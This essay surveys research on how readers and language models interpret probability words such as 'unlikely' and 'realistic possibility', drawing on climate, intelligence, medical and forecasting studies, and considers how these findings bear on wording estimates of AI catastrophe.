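In October 2000, a public inquiry led by the judge Lord Phillips found that the government had not lied, because it believed the risk was remote, but that its campaign of reassurance had been a mistake. Officials had cited the Southwood report as if it were settled science instead of a provisional opinion, and had overlooked its warning. Some had also called beef safe without explaining that its safety depended on the offal ban. People took such statements to mean that BSE could not infect them, and felt betrayed in 1996.

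The inquiry also criticised the government for playing down the importance of the offal ban when introducing it. In 1995, government vets were still finding pieces of spinal cord on carcasses that meat inspectors had passed as fit to eat.

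## What numbers do readers attach to probability words?

An official probability scale defines what analysts or scientists mean by "unlikely", but this helps only if readers understand the word in the same way. Most readers have never seen such a scale and rely on their own sense of the language. Adam Kucharski's *There's a realistic possibility you'll read this* (2026) describes an online quiz in which more than 5,000 people gave a number from 0% to 100% for each of 19 phrases, shown without context. The largest earlier open data set Kucharski could find covered just over a hundred people.

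Thimons (2026), in *Tidy Tuesday*, calculated the averages and spreads from the raw answers. A larger standard deviation means readers disagreed more. The middle 80% leaves out the lowest and highest tenths of the answers. The last two columns repeat the official intelligence ranges for the same words.

| Phrase | Mean | Standard deviation (points) | Middle 80% of answers | UK range | US range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
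| Remote chance | 9% | 9.9 | 1–20% | Up to about 5% | 1–5% |
| Highly unlikely | 9% | 12.4 | 1–20% | 10–20% | – |
| Unlikely | 19% | 11.3 | 5–30% | 25–35% | 20–45% |
| May happen | 42% | 17.0 | 20–60% | – | – |
| Realistic possibility | 57% | 20.5 | 25–80% | 40–50% | – |
| Likely | 73% | 10.3 | 60–85% | 55–75% | 55–80% |
| Highly likely | 85% | 10.9 | 75–95% | 80–90% | – |
| Almost certain | 94% | 5.8 | 90–99% | 95–100% | 95–99% |

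Quiz respondents' estimates varied more for "realistic possibility" than for any of the other 18 phrases, with a standard deviation about twice that of "likely". British analysts use the phrase for a chance of 40% to just under 50%, but at least a tenth of respondents put it at 25% or less, and at least a tenth at 80% or more. Sherman Kent found a similar spread among his colleagues in 1951, when their estimates for "serious possibility" ranged from 20% to 80%.

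Readers can also agree with each other and still misunderstand the writer. A 42% chance is "unlikely" in an American report and a "realistic possibility" in a British one. The quiz's median answers for those phrases were 20% and 60%, so a typical reader would think the British report was giving a much higher estimate. On the British scale, "remote chance" means a lower probability than "highly unlikely", but the median answer for both was 5%.

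Writers often choose "could" or "may" to avoid giving a probability, but readers supply one anyway. Their median estimate was 40% for each of "could happen", "may happen" and "might happen", and when Kucharski asked whether "could happen" or "might happen" was more probable, people split almost evenly. Readers also attach probabilities to "possible", which Kent reserved for events with no assigned odds. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025), a review of how people and language models express doubt, reports studies in which people used and interpreted "possible" to mean anything from 17% to 89%, with an average of 42%.

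The people who took the quiz chose to do so, and they were not typical of the public. About two in five said they lived in the UK, more than a quarter said they lived in the US, and 77% gave English as their first language. Thimons notes that they were also highly educated. Within this group, background made little difference to the estimates. Americans' estimates, for example, were only about 1.03 times as high as Britons'. That is mildly reassuring, but it doesn't show how people who wouldn't choose to take such a quiz understand probability words.

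Some of the spread also comes from mistakes. In a separate analysis in *CAPphrase* (2026), Kucharski removed answers more than four standard deviations from a phrase's mean, to exclude people who had probably misread "highly unlikely" as "highly likely". The raw figures in the table include those answers. A more serious limit for anyone writing about catastrophes is that the data set contains only whole percentages (TidyTuesday, *How likely is ‘likely’?*, 2026). Someone who thought a "remote chance" was one in 10,000 had to answer 0% or 1%.

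### Probability words in climate reports

Readers of a real report can use the rest of the sentence to interpret a probability word. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, tested whether this context is enough to convey the intended probability. They paid 223 volunteers at the University of Illinois to read 13 sentences based on the IPCC's 2007 report. For each sentence, the volunteers gave their best estimate of the probability the IPCC's authors had in mind, along with the lowest and highest values they might have meant.

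The researchers compared four ways of presenting the sentences. The first group saw only the words. The second also saw the IPCC's table of definitions and could return to it with a click. The third saw the official numerical range beside each term, and the fourth saw a narrower range. The table below combines the first two groups, who saw no numerical ranges in the text, into one category and the last two into another.

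| Term | IPCC definition | Median estimate, no numbers in the text | Median estimate, range in the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | At least 90% | 86% | 90% |
| Likely | At least 66% | 67% | 70% |
| Unlikely | At most 33% | 33% | 24% |
| Very unlikely | At most 10% | 33% | 17% |

Without numbers, readers interpreted the strong terms as closer to 50% than intended. A quarter of the volunteers put "very likely" below 70%, and the typical reader saw no difference between "unlikely" and "very unlikely". Printing numerical ranges in the text led readers to distinguish those two terms and reduced the share of best estimates outside the official range from 53% to 41%.

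The experiment may have made the negative terms look worse than they are. The IPCC uses these terms less often, so the researchers rewrote four sentences to include them. This produced some double negatives, such as a claim that cyclones are unlikely not to become more intense. The researchers found no systematic differences between sentences that used the same term, but they had rewritten all three "unlikely" sentences, so they had no unaltered one for comparison.

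*Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) summarises a much larger survey that confirmed the main result, with almost 11,000 valid responses from 24 countries in 17 languages. In every sample, people took the IPCC's terms to be closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. When people had access to the table of definitions, 27% of their best estimates on average matched the official meaning. This rose to 40% when the numerical range appeared beside the word. The share roughly doubled for the strongest terms, from 16% to 32% for "very unlikely" and from 19% to 37% for "very likely". Showing the ranges also made people's interpretations more similar across languages.

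### Why a table does so little

The simplest explanation is that people rarely look at the table. *Verbal probabilities* (Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, 2019) reports that participants in the 24-country survey opened it only about one time in eight. The 27% therefore mostly describes people who were guessing. In an earlier survey by Budescu's team, 21% of best estimates matched the official meaning when readers had no definitions, 19% when they had a table and 30% when they had ranges in the text.

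Wintle and colleagues ran a similar experiment with American intelligence reports and 924 people, just over half of them from Australia. Each person read eight statements, such as a forecast that the situation in Afghanistan would "very likely" continue to deteriorate, and gave a lowest, best and highest estimate of the probability the analysts meant. The researchers measured how far each person's range overlapped with the official one. For example, if a reader took "very unlikely" to mean 1–15% and the official range is 5–20%, the ranges share 10 of the 19 percentage points they cover together, an overlap of 53%.

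| How readers could see the official range | Average overlap | Best estimates inside the official range |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 32% | 59% |
| By clicking a link to a table | 39% | 64% |
| By holding the mouse over the word | 40% | 65% |
| In brackets after the word | 66% | 82% |

Only 47% of the people with a link to the table opened it, and they did so for an average of two statements out of eight. Even among those who opened it, the average overlap was only 44%. Readers can't tell from a familiar word like "unlikely" that it has a special definition, and those who check one term still have to remember the others. A table at the front of a long report is harder to reach than a link on the same screen, so it probably helps even less. People who come across a finding in a briefing or a news story may never see the table, but a range stated in the same sentence as the finding might be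 quoted with it.

Analysts have resisted printing numbers in the text because percentages can look like measurements. Wintle and colleagues describe a Canadian intelligence unit that included numbers from 2004 to 2011, writing phrases such as "very unlikely (1/10)". Its members objected at first but got used to the numbers. Alan Barnes, who promoted the change, reported that it made the unit more attentive to its judgements.

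The range printed beside a probability word can be narrower than the standard one. In the Illinois experiment, some volunteers saw a five-point range beside "very likely", while others saw the official ten-point range. The first group thought the authors' estimate could vary by about 11 points, and the second by about 23. Budescu and colleagues therefore suggest that authors print a narrower range when their evidence supports it, so that one finding might be "likely (66–85%)" and another "likely (80–90%)".

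### The errors that remain

Printing the range beside a probability word does not stop readers from choosing numbers outside it. In the 24-country survey, 60% of best estimates fell outside a range printed in the same sentence, compared with only 18% in the intelligence experiment. The IPCC's definitions probably account for much of the difference. Its "very likely" starts at 90%, while American intelligence analysts use the phrase for 80–95%, so an estimate of 85% falls outside the IPCC's range but within the analysts' range.

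The IPCC also stated only one end of its ranges. A reader who sees "likely (greater than 66%)" may wonder whether the range stops at 90%, where "very likely" begins, or goes up to 100%. Wintle and colleagues cite an experiment in which writing out both ends, as in "66–100%", brought people's answers closer to the intended meaning.

Some readers may understand a range but not believe it. In Budescu's larger surveys, people's interpretations varied with their ideology and their beliefs about climate change, although the smaller Illinois study found no consistent pattern like this. In the intelligence experiment, political orientation made no clear difference to people's best estimates. A range may therefore help less on subjects where readers have already taken sides, as many people have on AI.

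A range also clarifies only the probability, not the event. The Illinois volunteers gave "likely" a higher number in a sentence about "the most extreme hot nights, cold nights and cold days" than in one about a 4-metre rise in sea level. Budescu and colleagues think this may be partly because the first event is vague. If a report added "(5–10%)" to a sentence about AI takeover, readers could still take "takeover" to mean anything from a rigged election to human extinction.

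Writers cannot correct for this by choosing a stronger word, because readers' errors do not always go in the same direction. In one of Budescu's climate surveys, people on average took "likely" to mean 54% and "unlikely" to mean 44%. In Wintle and colleagues' study, which concerned intelligence analysis, the averages were 73% and 29%, both further from 50% than the midpoints of the official American ranges. The two studies used different people, sentences and definitions, so it is hard to say which difference caused the gap.

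All these experiments measured what people thought the authors meant. They did not test whether a printed range leads to better decisions.

### Definitions based on readers' own usage

An organisation could change its official definitions to suit its readers instead of teaching readers the existing ones. Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2015), in *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, tried this with the American answers to the 24-country survey. They used each person's lowest, best and highest values for a phrase to estimate how well every probability fitted it, and averaged the results over about 340 people to get a curve for each phrase. They set the boundary between "unlikely" and "very unlikely" where the two curves crossed.

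The ranges they found were 0–15% for "very unlikely", 15–40% for "unlikely", 40–75% for "likely" and 75–100% for "very likely". They then checked these definitions against the answers of British and Australian readers. About 26% of those readers' estimates matched the IPCC's definitions, while 40–50% matched the new ones.

This is a large improvement, but part of it comes from making the ranges wider. "Very likely" covers 25 points in the new scale and only 10 in the IPCC's, so more answers fall inside it and the term is less informative. The new scale would also let a scientist call an event with a 42% chance "likely", which few readers would accept. This happened because the researchers had to divide the whole scale among only four terms. With a middle term such as "about even", "likely" would presumably start above 50%. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that the boundaries depend on how many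 terms a scale has and whether it has one in the middle.

They repeated the exercise for intelligence, using 34 Canadian analysts to build a scale and 27 British analysts to test it. On average, 79% of the British analysts' answers matched the new scale's definitions, compared with 53% for the American scale and 56% for the scale British Defence Intelligence then used. For most phrases, the British analysts' own usage was closer to the American scale than to the British one.

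Experienced professionals disagreed too. The British analysts put "likely" at 74% on average, with a standard deviation of 20 points, about twice the spread in Kucharski's quiz. They put "remote chance" at 17% on average, with a standard deviation of 32 points. A spread that large around such a low average means that a few analysts gave very high numbers, perhaps by mistake, and a few mistakes can greatly change the results in a group this small. The Canadians put "remote chance" slightly above "very unlikely", though the American scale ranks it lower.

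Ho and colleagues conclude that no single scale will suit every subject, and they recommend combining words with numbers when the evidence does not justify numbers alone. An agency could define probability words close to ordinary usage and also print the numerical range beside each word. Readers would then not have to change how they interpret the words as much.

### Language models as readers and writers

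Language models now draft and summarise reports, so a probability word may pass through a model before it reaches a person. If the model attaches a different number to the word than the writer did, its summary can change the estimate even when the stated facts stay the same.

*Use of probabilistic phrases in a coordination game* (2023) found that GPT-4 gave "low risk" different probabilities in two contexts. *An Evaluation of Estimative Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (Tang, Shen and Kejriwal, 2024) compared several models with people on 17 expressions and found that the language of the question could also matter. For GPT-3.5, the typical number for "highly likely" differed by 10 points between English and Chinese. According to the headline of an article about this research, which USC Viterbi listed in March 2026, chatbots mean 80% when they say "likely" but people hear 65%. People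 in Kucharski's quiz gave "likely" an average of 73%, which would narrow that gap from 15 points to 7.

Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, asked 19 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, what probability each of 11 expressions describes. They put each question to each model ten times and compared the answers with averages from 20 older studies of people. The models ranked the expressions in the same order as people and agreed with them on "impossible", "even chance" and "certain", but tended to give higher numbers for the rest. The biggest difference was for "possible", which averaged about 51% for the models and 37% for people.

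If a model uses "unlikely" for a 25% chance and readers take it to mean 20%, a warning about a danger becomes slightly too reassuring. Petridis and colleagues found weak evidence that the gap is slightly larger, by about 2 points, for negative words than for positive ones.

The comparison between models and people also depends on the older studies. People's averages for "likely" and "unlikely" add up to 85% in those studies and 92% in Kucharski's quiz, while the models' averages add up to about 96%. The models would look more human if compared with Kucharski's participants, either because usage has changed since the older studies or because his participants are unusual.

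A model that drafts a report has to turn numbers into words, and a model that summarises it may have to turn the words back into numbers. Petridis and colleagues simulated this by asking a model for a word to fit a given number, then asking separately what number the word means. The second number differed from the first by an average of 4.5 percentage points for GPT-5.5 and 6.6 for Claude Opus 4.5. Four smaller models had average errors above 25 points, which is worse than always answering 50%. An error of 4.5 points hardly matters for a 60% chance, but it could turn a 1% chance of catastrophe into more than 5%. The safest instruction for a model that summarises risk reports is therefore to copy any range in the original sentence.

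How often a model is right when it uses a probability word can also differ from how it defines the word. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, had models answer questions and say how sure they were. They then calculated which number for each phrase best predicted whether the answer was right, rather than asking what the phrases meant. For GPT-4o on a set of science questions, the number was 68% for "almost certain" and 36% for "very likely", while people usually take these phrases to mean 92% and 85%.

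The individual figures are unreliable. "Likely" scored exactly 0%, and three unrelated phrases all scored 35.5%, which suggests that the calculation had few examples of some phrases. But the distinction still matters to anyone who asks a model to assess a risk rather than summarise someone else's assessment. GPT-4o, one of the 19 models that Petridis and colleagues tested, could put probability words in the same order as people do, but that does not show that events it calls "very likely" happen about 85% of the time.

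## How are words for unlikely disasters misread?

Assessors often describe an AI catastrophe as unlikely, remote or very low in probability. Official lexicons are least helpful for probabilities this low. The table below shows the term each assigns to a 1 in 200 chance and a 1 in 100,000 chance. The last row is the European Union's suggested scale for side effects in medicine leaflets, as reproduced in *An Appropriate Verbal Probability Lexicon for Communicating Surgical Risks Is Unlikely to Exist* (Harris, Tran and colleagues, 2022).

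| Scale | Lowest term | Range | 1 in 200 | 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US intelligence | Almost no chance, remote | 1–5% | No term | No term |
| UK intelligence | Remote chance | Above 0% to about 5% | Remote chance | Remote chance |
| IPCC | Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% | Exceptionally unlikely | Exceptionally unlikely |
| EFSA | Almost impossible | 0–1% | Almost impossible | Almost impossible |
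| EU medicine leaflets | Very rare | Up to 0.01% | Uncommon | Very rare |

A 1 in 200 chance is 500 times a 1 in 100,000 chance, but only the leaflet scale distinguishes between them. If a disaster would cost 100 billion dollars, the average loss is 500 million dollars at the higher chance and 1 million at the lower. Spending 10 million dollars to prevent the disaster would be a bargain at the higher chance but a waste at the lower.

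A side effect with a probability just above 10% is "very common" in a medicine leaflet, while an event just below 10% can be "very unlikely" in an IPCC report. Laypeople also tend to overestimate the frequencies that the leaflet terms stand for. Britain's medicines regulator recommended using the terms only with the numbers beside them.

### Could a better set of words work?

Harris and colleagues wanted to build a lexicon of probability terms for ear, nose and throat surgery that would match the way people already talk. They first asked 49 trainee surgeons which terms they used with patients. The trainees listed 84 expressions, 56 of which came from only one trainee each.

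The researchers then asked 44 surgeons and 60 laypeople to put numbers on the ten most common terms. The laypeople gave higher numbers than the surgeons did for all ten, including "rare", "unlikely" and "low risk". Their ranges for "extremely rare" were also much wider, with a median width of 2 percentage points, compared with 0.1 among surgeons.

In a third study, Harris and colleagues showed another group of laypeople ten probabilities, from 0.01% to 60%, and asked for a term to describe each. Only 14 of the 94 people who gave usable answers used ten different terms. Eighteen people described a 10% chance as "unlikely" and 17 described a 0.1% chance that way, but only three used the word for both. The researchers dropped their plan to test a new lexicon and recommended numbers for any subject in which people have to distinguish between very small but very different probabilities.

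They also considered the objection that patients may not need ten levels. If the difference between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000 almost never changes a decision about an operation, five terms could be enough. Five terms are less likely to be enough for governments, because such a difference can decide whether an expensive precaution is worthwhile. The participants also had to think of their own terms, and might have done better with an official scale in front of them. But few readers in the surveys of climate and intelligence reports opened the table of definitions when they had one.

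### Worse outcomes, higher numbers

Readers also tend to attach a higher number to the same probability word when the outcome is worse. A patient might therefore take "unlikely" to mean a higher probability for permanent deafness than for a sore throat. Harris and colleagues cite several studies of how an outcome's severity affects these interpretations, including Weber and Hilton (1990) and Harris and Corner (2011).

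Politeness may explain part of this effect, as Bonnefon and Villejoubert argued in 2006. If patients expect a doctor to soften bad news, they may assume the true probability is higher than the doctor implies. Readers of a company's safety report could make a similar correction, since the company has a reason to sound reassuring.

Readers also interpret words like "unlikely" according to how common they believe an event is. "Rain is unlikely" may suggest a higher chance in London than in Madrid. For AI takeover, this could work against the effect of severity, because the outcome is terrible but many people find it far-fetched. The same word could then lead a worried reader to overestimate the risk and a sceptical one to underestimate it.

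### Reasons for and reasons against

Two phrases can express similar probabilities but lead to different decisions. Teigen and Brun (1999), as summarised by Juanchich (2024), asked people whether they would recommend a medical treatment. The share who said yes was 91% when the treatment had "a possibility" of being effective, 58% when it had a "30–35% chance", and 32% when it was "quite uncertain" to be effective.

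Psychologists call this property of a phrase its *directionality*, meaning whether it makes people think about the event happening or not happening. They can measure it by asking people to complete a sentence such as "It is unlikely that the area will be flooded, because …" with a reason for or against a flood. Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues (2025), in *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science*, gave 301 UK residents one of four phrases:

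| Phrase | Average probability | Chose a reason against the event | Chose a sea-level rise outside the projected range |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is unlikely | 19% | 91% | 61% |
| The likelihood is low | 18% | 86% | 40% |
| There is a small probability | 15% | 43% | 21% |
| There is a small possibility | 15% | 21% | 23% |

People responded to "the likelihood is low" much as they did to "unlikely", even though it contains no "un-" or "not". Avoiding negative words is therefore not enough to make a phrase focus readers on the possibility that the event will happen.

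Readers can also mistake a statement about likelihood for one about confidence. In another of the 2025 experiments, people estimated how many scientists out of 100 would agree with an IPCC projection about global warming reaching 3°C. The average estimate was 42 when the IPCC called this "unlikely", 59 when it said there was "a small probability" and 62 when it gave a "10–33% probability". Some people may simply have thought "unlikely" was wrong. In a later experiment, the effect was small or absent when the projected change was larger than people expected.

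In *Negations in uncertainty lexicon affect attention, decision-making and trust* (2020), Juanchich, Shepherd and Sirota tested whether negative or positive wording of a probability affects decisions. In their game, 55 people read landslide forecasts and decided whether to evacuate an area. Half the forecasts used the IPCC's terms, such as "unlikely", and half used positive equivalents, such as "a small probability". Players earned 20 points for a correct evacuation, lost 5 for a needless one and lost 50 if they stayed and a landslide happened.

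With the positive terms, players failed to evacuate before a landslide in 6% of decisions, compared with 11% for the IPCC's terms. But they evacuated needlessly in 31% of decisions, compared with 17%. They made more mistakes overall with the positive terms but scored more points, because they lost ten times as many points for a missed landslide as for a false alarm.

That result depended on the rules of the game. If *p* is the probability of a landslide, evacuating earns 20*p* − 5(1 − *p*) points on average and staying earns −50*p*, so evacuating is better whenever *p* is above about 6.7%. The researchers set the probabilities at the top of the IPCC's range for each term, at 1%, 10%, 33% and 66%. Evacuating was the better choice for three of the four terms, so wording that encouraged it was likely to help. If the "unlikely" landslides had happened 3% of the time instead of 33%, evacuating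 would have scored worse than staying. The experiment shows that the direction of the wording can change decisions, but not that positive wording generally improves them.

The evidence is also weaker for the rarest events. In a separate test about passing an exam, whether a term was positive or negative had no reliable effect on people's attention when it meant 0–1%, but it did at higher probabilities. In the landslide game, players evacuated more often with the positive wording even at 0–1%. Evidence about worry is mixed too. In one of the 2025 experiments, "unlikely" and "a small probability" caused similar concern about climate change, but in the next, "a small probability" caused more.

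### The ends of the range

People often use "possible" for the highest value in a range, even when that value is rare. Juanchich, Teigen and Gourdon (2013), in *Top scores are possible, bottom scores are certain*, showed 50 people a chart of laptop battery life, which ranged from 1.5 to 3.5 hours, and asked them to complete "it is possible that the battery will last … hours". In this and two similar tasks, 73% to 77% of people chose the highest value, although the charts showed it was rare. Yet when the researchers asked a group of Norwegian students what probability "possible" conveys, the average answer was 53%.

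"Unlikely" can lead people to imagine outcomes even more extreme than those projected. The last column of the table above comes from a task in which people looked at a graph of sea-level projections and chose a rise that fitted their phrase. Most of those given "unlikely" picked a value outside the projected range. The researchers repeated the task with a simpler graph that showed how many climate models supported each value. Even then, 60% of people given "unlikely" chose a value that no model had produced, compared with 11% of those given "a small possibility". People who had understood the graph did this as often as those who had not.

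A writer who calls a one-metre rise "unlikely" may mean that it has a 20% chance, while some readers conclude that the models do not predict it at all. *When Unlikely Outcomes Occur* (Jenkins, Harris and Lark, 2018) describes earlier work which found that adding a number after the word does not prevent this misreading. Putting the number first, as in "20% likelihood (unlikely)", almost eliminates it.

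### When the unlikely happens

When an event with a 20% chance happens, readers may conclude that the forecaster was wrong. Jenkins and colleagues told 291 people that lava was "unlikely" to travel 3.5 kilometres, had a "20% likelihood" of doing so, or both. They then told everyone the lava had gone further, and asked again how trustworthy and knowledgeable the expert seemed.

The forecaster's ratings fell with every wording, but they fell most with "unlikely" and least with "20% likelihood". Writing "unlikely (20% likelihood)" did little to limit the drop. In a second experiment, about floods and forest fires, a range of 10–30% limited the drop about as well as the single figure. In a third, there was no reliable difference between that range, a narrower one and the single figure. A forecaster can therefore admit some imprecision by giving a range without a larger drop in ratings.

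The forecast's wording did not reliably change what people said they would do after it failed. In the volcano experiment, it had no significant effect on their decisions about evacuating next time. After a flood or fire, people were willing to pay more for home insurance, but whether the forecast had used words made no significant difference to the amount.

Jenkins and colleagues suspected that forecasters lost credibility for saying "unlikely" because the word directs attention to the event not happening. A follow-up with 436 people, *Maintaining credibility when communicating uncertainty* (Jenkins and Harris, 2018), only partly supported this. When a low-probability event happened, people thought "doubtful" had been less correct than "a small chance", but forecasters who said "doubtful" did not lose more credibility. Jenkins and Harris suggest that "small chance" may not clearly direct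 attention either way. Replacing "unlikely" with a positive phrase may therefore protect a forecaster's credibility less than giving a number.

### "Very low but not negligible"

Some AI risk reports describe the risk of catastrophe as "very low but not negligible". None of these experiments tested AI reports, so applying their results to this phrase is an inference.

None of the four official lexicons compared above includes "very low", and "not negligible" sets a minimum that depends on which risks the reader would ignore. If one reader ignores anything below one in a million and another thinks "very low" goes up to 5%, the phrase could cover probabilities that differ by a factor of 50,000. Readers who imagine human extinction may choose a number near the top of that range, especially if they suspect the company of softening bad news.

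The phrase is arguably more balanced than "very low" alone. "The risk is very low" resembles "the likelihood is low", which led most people to think of reasons why the event might not happen, while "not negligible" draws attention back to the possibility that it will. Juanchich, Shepherd and Sirota suggest a similar combination, "unlikely but there is a small probability", to avoid favouring either side, though they find it cumbersome. Such wording works only if people repeat both halves, which British ministers seldom did with the Southwood panel's verdict on BSE.

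The experiments on extreme values suggest that readers may also picture a more extreme outcome than the writer meant. If a company defines "catastrophe" as any event that kills at least 1,000 people and calls the probability "very low", a reader might picture the end of humanity, dismiss it as beyond anything the evidence supports, and overlook the smaller disasters that the company included.

A company that describes many risks as "very low" should also expect some of the events to happen. If it uses the phrase for 20 independent risks, each with a 5% chance, the probability that at least one occurs is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Publishing the 5% figures would let readers compare the number of incidents with the number expected. Readers given only the words could not make that comparison, and the volcano and flood experiments suggest that they would judge the company more harshly.

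## Are numbers better than words?

Before the Bay of Pigs invasion in 1961, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately agreed that a force of Cuban exiles had about a 30% chance of toppling Fidel Castro. In their written report, they told President Kennedy that the plan had "a fair chance of success". The report's author meant "not too good", but Kennedy thought the odds were favourable. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) uses the episode to show the harm a vague phrase can do.

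With the 30% figure, Kennedy could have compared the invasion with other plans. He could also have multiplied it by other estimates, which is impossible with phrases like "a fair chance" and "about even". For example, if a new government had a 50% chance of lasting a year after a successful invasion, the plan had only a 15% chance of achieving both.

Researchers can also score numerical forecasts once they know what happened. A common measure, the *Brier score*, is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A 60% forecast scores 0.16 if the event happens and 0.36 if it doesn't. A single score may reflect luck, but an average over hundreds of forecasts shows how accurate the forecaster is.

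### How much accuracy do words lose?

Friedman and colleagues used Brier scores to estimate how much information is lost when forecasts are stated in vague language. They took 888,328 forecasts that 1,832 volunteers made between 2011 and 2015, in tournaments sponsored by an American intelligence research agency. The 380 questions covered events such as whether North Korea would test a nuclear bomb by a given date. The researchers replaced each volunteer's percentage with the midpoint of a wider band, as if the volunteer had used a word instead, and scored the forecasts again.

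The table shows the average increase in error. The seven-band scale uses the official American probability terms. The three-band scale represents low, moderate and high confidence, and the two-band scale represents phrases such as "we judge", which mean only that a claim is more likely than not.

| Forecasters | Seven official terms | Three bands | Two bands |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.7% | 11.8% | 31.4% |
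| Untrained, working alone | 0.5% | 5.9% | 15.0% |
| Trained, working in groups | 0.8% | 17.8% | 48.6% |
| Superforecasters | 6.1% | 236.1% | 562.0% |

Most forecasters lost hardly any accuracy with the official terms. The large losses came from cruder language. *Superforecasters*, the most accurate 2% of participants each year, lost more because many of their forecasts were both extreme and right. A 98% forecast of an event that happens scores 0.0004 (lower is better). Rounded to 83%, the midpoint of the top band of three, it scores 0.028, about 70 times as much. A few such questions can greatly raise the average, and the superforecasters' median loss with three bands was a more modest 55%.

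The official terms probably lose more than 0.7% in practice. Friedman and colleagues measured only what writers discard when they choose a word. Their calculation assumes that readers take every term to mean the middle of its official range, but the experiments on "unlikely" and "realistic possibility" show that readers don't.

The results are less encouraging for very small probabilities. In one analysis, the researchers rounded forecasts into seven equal bands, which turned 1% into 7%, and scored them with a rule that penalizes confident mistakes more heavily. Rounding slightly improved the most extreme forecasts from the whole group but made those from superforecasters much worse. A precise small probability is therefore useful only if it comes from a skilled forecaster. The forecasts were also for an average of 76 days ahead, while estimates of AI catastrophe are often for decades ahead.

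Forecasters did not need special talents to benefit from precision. An hour of training in probability helped, while education and numeracy made little difference once the researchers accounted for overall accuracy. Analysts who dislike putting figures on their judgements, whom Sherman Kent called "poets", may be better at it than they think.

### Do ranges reduce trust?

Officials sometimes give an estimate without a range because they fear that admitting uncertainty will make the public trust them less. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports five experiments, with 5,780 people in total, that tested whether it does. In the first, some participants read only an estimate, such as 1,484,000 unemployed people in the UK. Others also saw a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, or a sentence saying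 that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower".

On a scale from 1 to 7, trust in the number averaged 4.5 when no uncertainty was stated, 4.3 with the range and 3.5 with the sentence. Across the four online experiments, a range lowered trust in the number by 0.15 standard deviations and had almost no effect on trust in its source. The sentence lowered trust in the number by 0.55 standard deviations and trust in its source by 0.21. The fifth experiment used a live BBC News article about unemployment. Adding "between 3.7% and 4.1%" made readers see the figure as less certain but had no measurable effect on their trust.

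This is good evidence that an honest range does little damage to trust, but weaker evidence that numbers work better than words. The sentence warned that the figure might be wrong without indicating by how much, so it gave readers less information than the range did, and they were right to trust it less. When van der Bles and colleagues halved or doubled the width of the range, people thought the figure about as uncertain as before. A reader might therefore respond to "between 1% and 20%" much as they would to "between 8% and 12%", though the two could justify very different decisions.

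All five experiments concerned present or past facts that statisticians or scientists had estimated from data. Readers may be less forgiving of a range that rests on expert guesses about the future.

### The Pentagon's experiment with percentages

In January 1976 the US Defense Intelligence Agency began testing numerical estimates on officials who had to use them. As Marchio recounts, analysts gave selected judgements a percentage for how likely they were to be valid and a letter, from A to C, for confidence in the sources. The deputy secretary of defense, Robert Ellsworth, pushed hardest for the change and had complained repeatedly about phrases like "it is believed". Samuel Wilson, who became the agency's director that May, thought that intelligence analysts should be able to give percentages if weather forecasters could.

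The agency then asked 750 readers of its short reports what they thought. Most of the 128 who replied liked the percentages, which they felt made the agency's judgements more credible, but few liked the letters. In July the agency began attaching percentages for likelihood to all major judgements in these reports and dropped the letters, which had stated its confidence separately.

Only 17% of the readers replied, and those who liked the change may have been more likely to respond. The 97 producers and users of intelligence interviewed for another study in 1977 seemed satisfied with "probably" and "likely", although they admitted that readers understood these words differently. None of them mentioned the numerical scales as an example to follow. But according to a 1978 government report, one group of Pentagon officials singled out the percentages for praise. Marchio concludes that defence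 officials have generally supported numbers more than other users of intelligence have.

The practice lasted until at least August 1977 and probably for about two more years. Marchio found no definitive record of why it ended, but Ellsworth and Wilson had both left in 1977, and other crises and budget cuts were distracting the agencies. Some analysts had also warned that percentages made their hunches look more precise than they were. Don Mathis, who wrote some of the reports, blamed a lack of training and the failure to check consistently whether judgements proved accurate.

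The agency's failure to score its forecasts probably did the most harm to the case for percentages. It could not show that "70%" was more informative than "probably", so it put up with the objections to numbers without gaining one of their main benefits. Researchers who later scored Canadian intelligence forecasts found that the analysts had been too cautious, which nobody could have learned from unscored judgements.

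### The case against a number for AI catastrophe

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) object to governments basing policy on estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction, though not to forecasting in general. Such policies can be costly and can limit people's freedom, for example by restricting the open release of AI models, so a government should be able to justify the estimate to a sceptic. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that it can't do so from past cases, theory or a forecaster's track record.

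Insurers estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, who form a *reference class*. Narayanan and Kapoor find no such class for extinction by AI. They argue that we can learn nothing from animal extinctions, the industrial revolution or deadly accidents about whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019) record the common reply that every event is unique in some way, and that how unique it is depends on the choice of reference class. This shows that unique events can have useful probabilities, which Narayanan and Kapoor already accept. They consider uniqueness a matter of degree, and AI extinction far more unique than any election or currency crisis. A better answer is to divide the route to catastrophe into steps. Past cases can inform estimates for some of these, such as how long a company would take to notice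 that someone had broken into its systems. But experts would still have to guess at the steps without precedents, including whether an AI system would try to take control.

Scientists can estimate the risk from an asteroid large enough to cause a global catastrophe without having seen one hit the Earth. They use observations of thousands of small impacts to estimate how often larger ones occur, and physics to calculate what size would ruin agriculture worldwide. As Narayanan and Kapoor point out, no accepted theory allows a similar estimate for AI. But good forecasters often manage without a theory. The superforecasters drew on whatever information seemed useful and adapted their approach to each question. They could also see within months whether their approach was working, which is impossible for a forecast about 2100.

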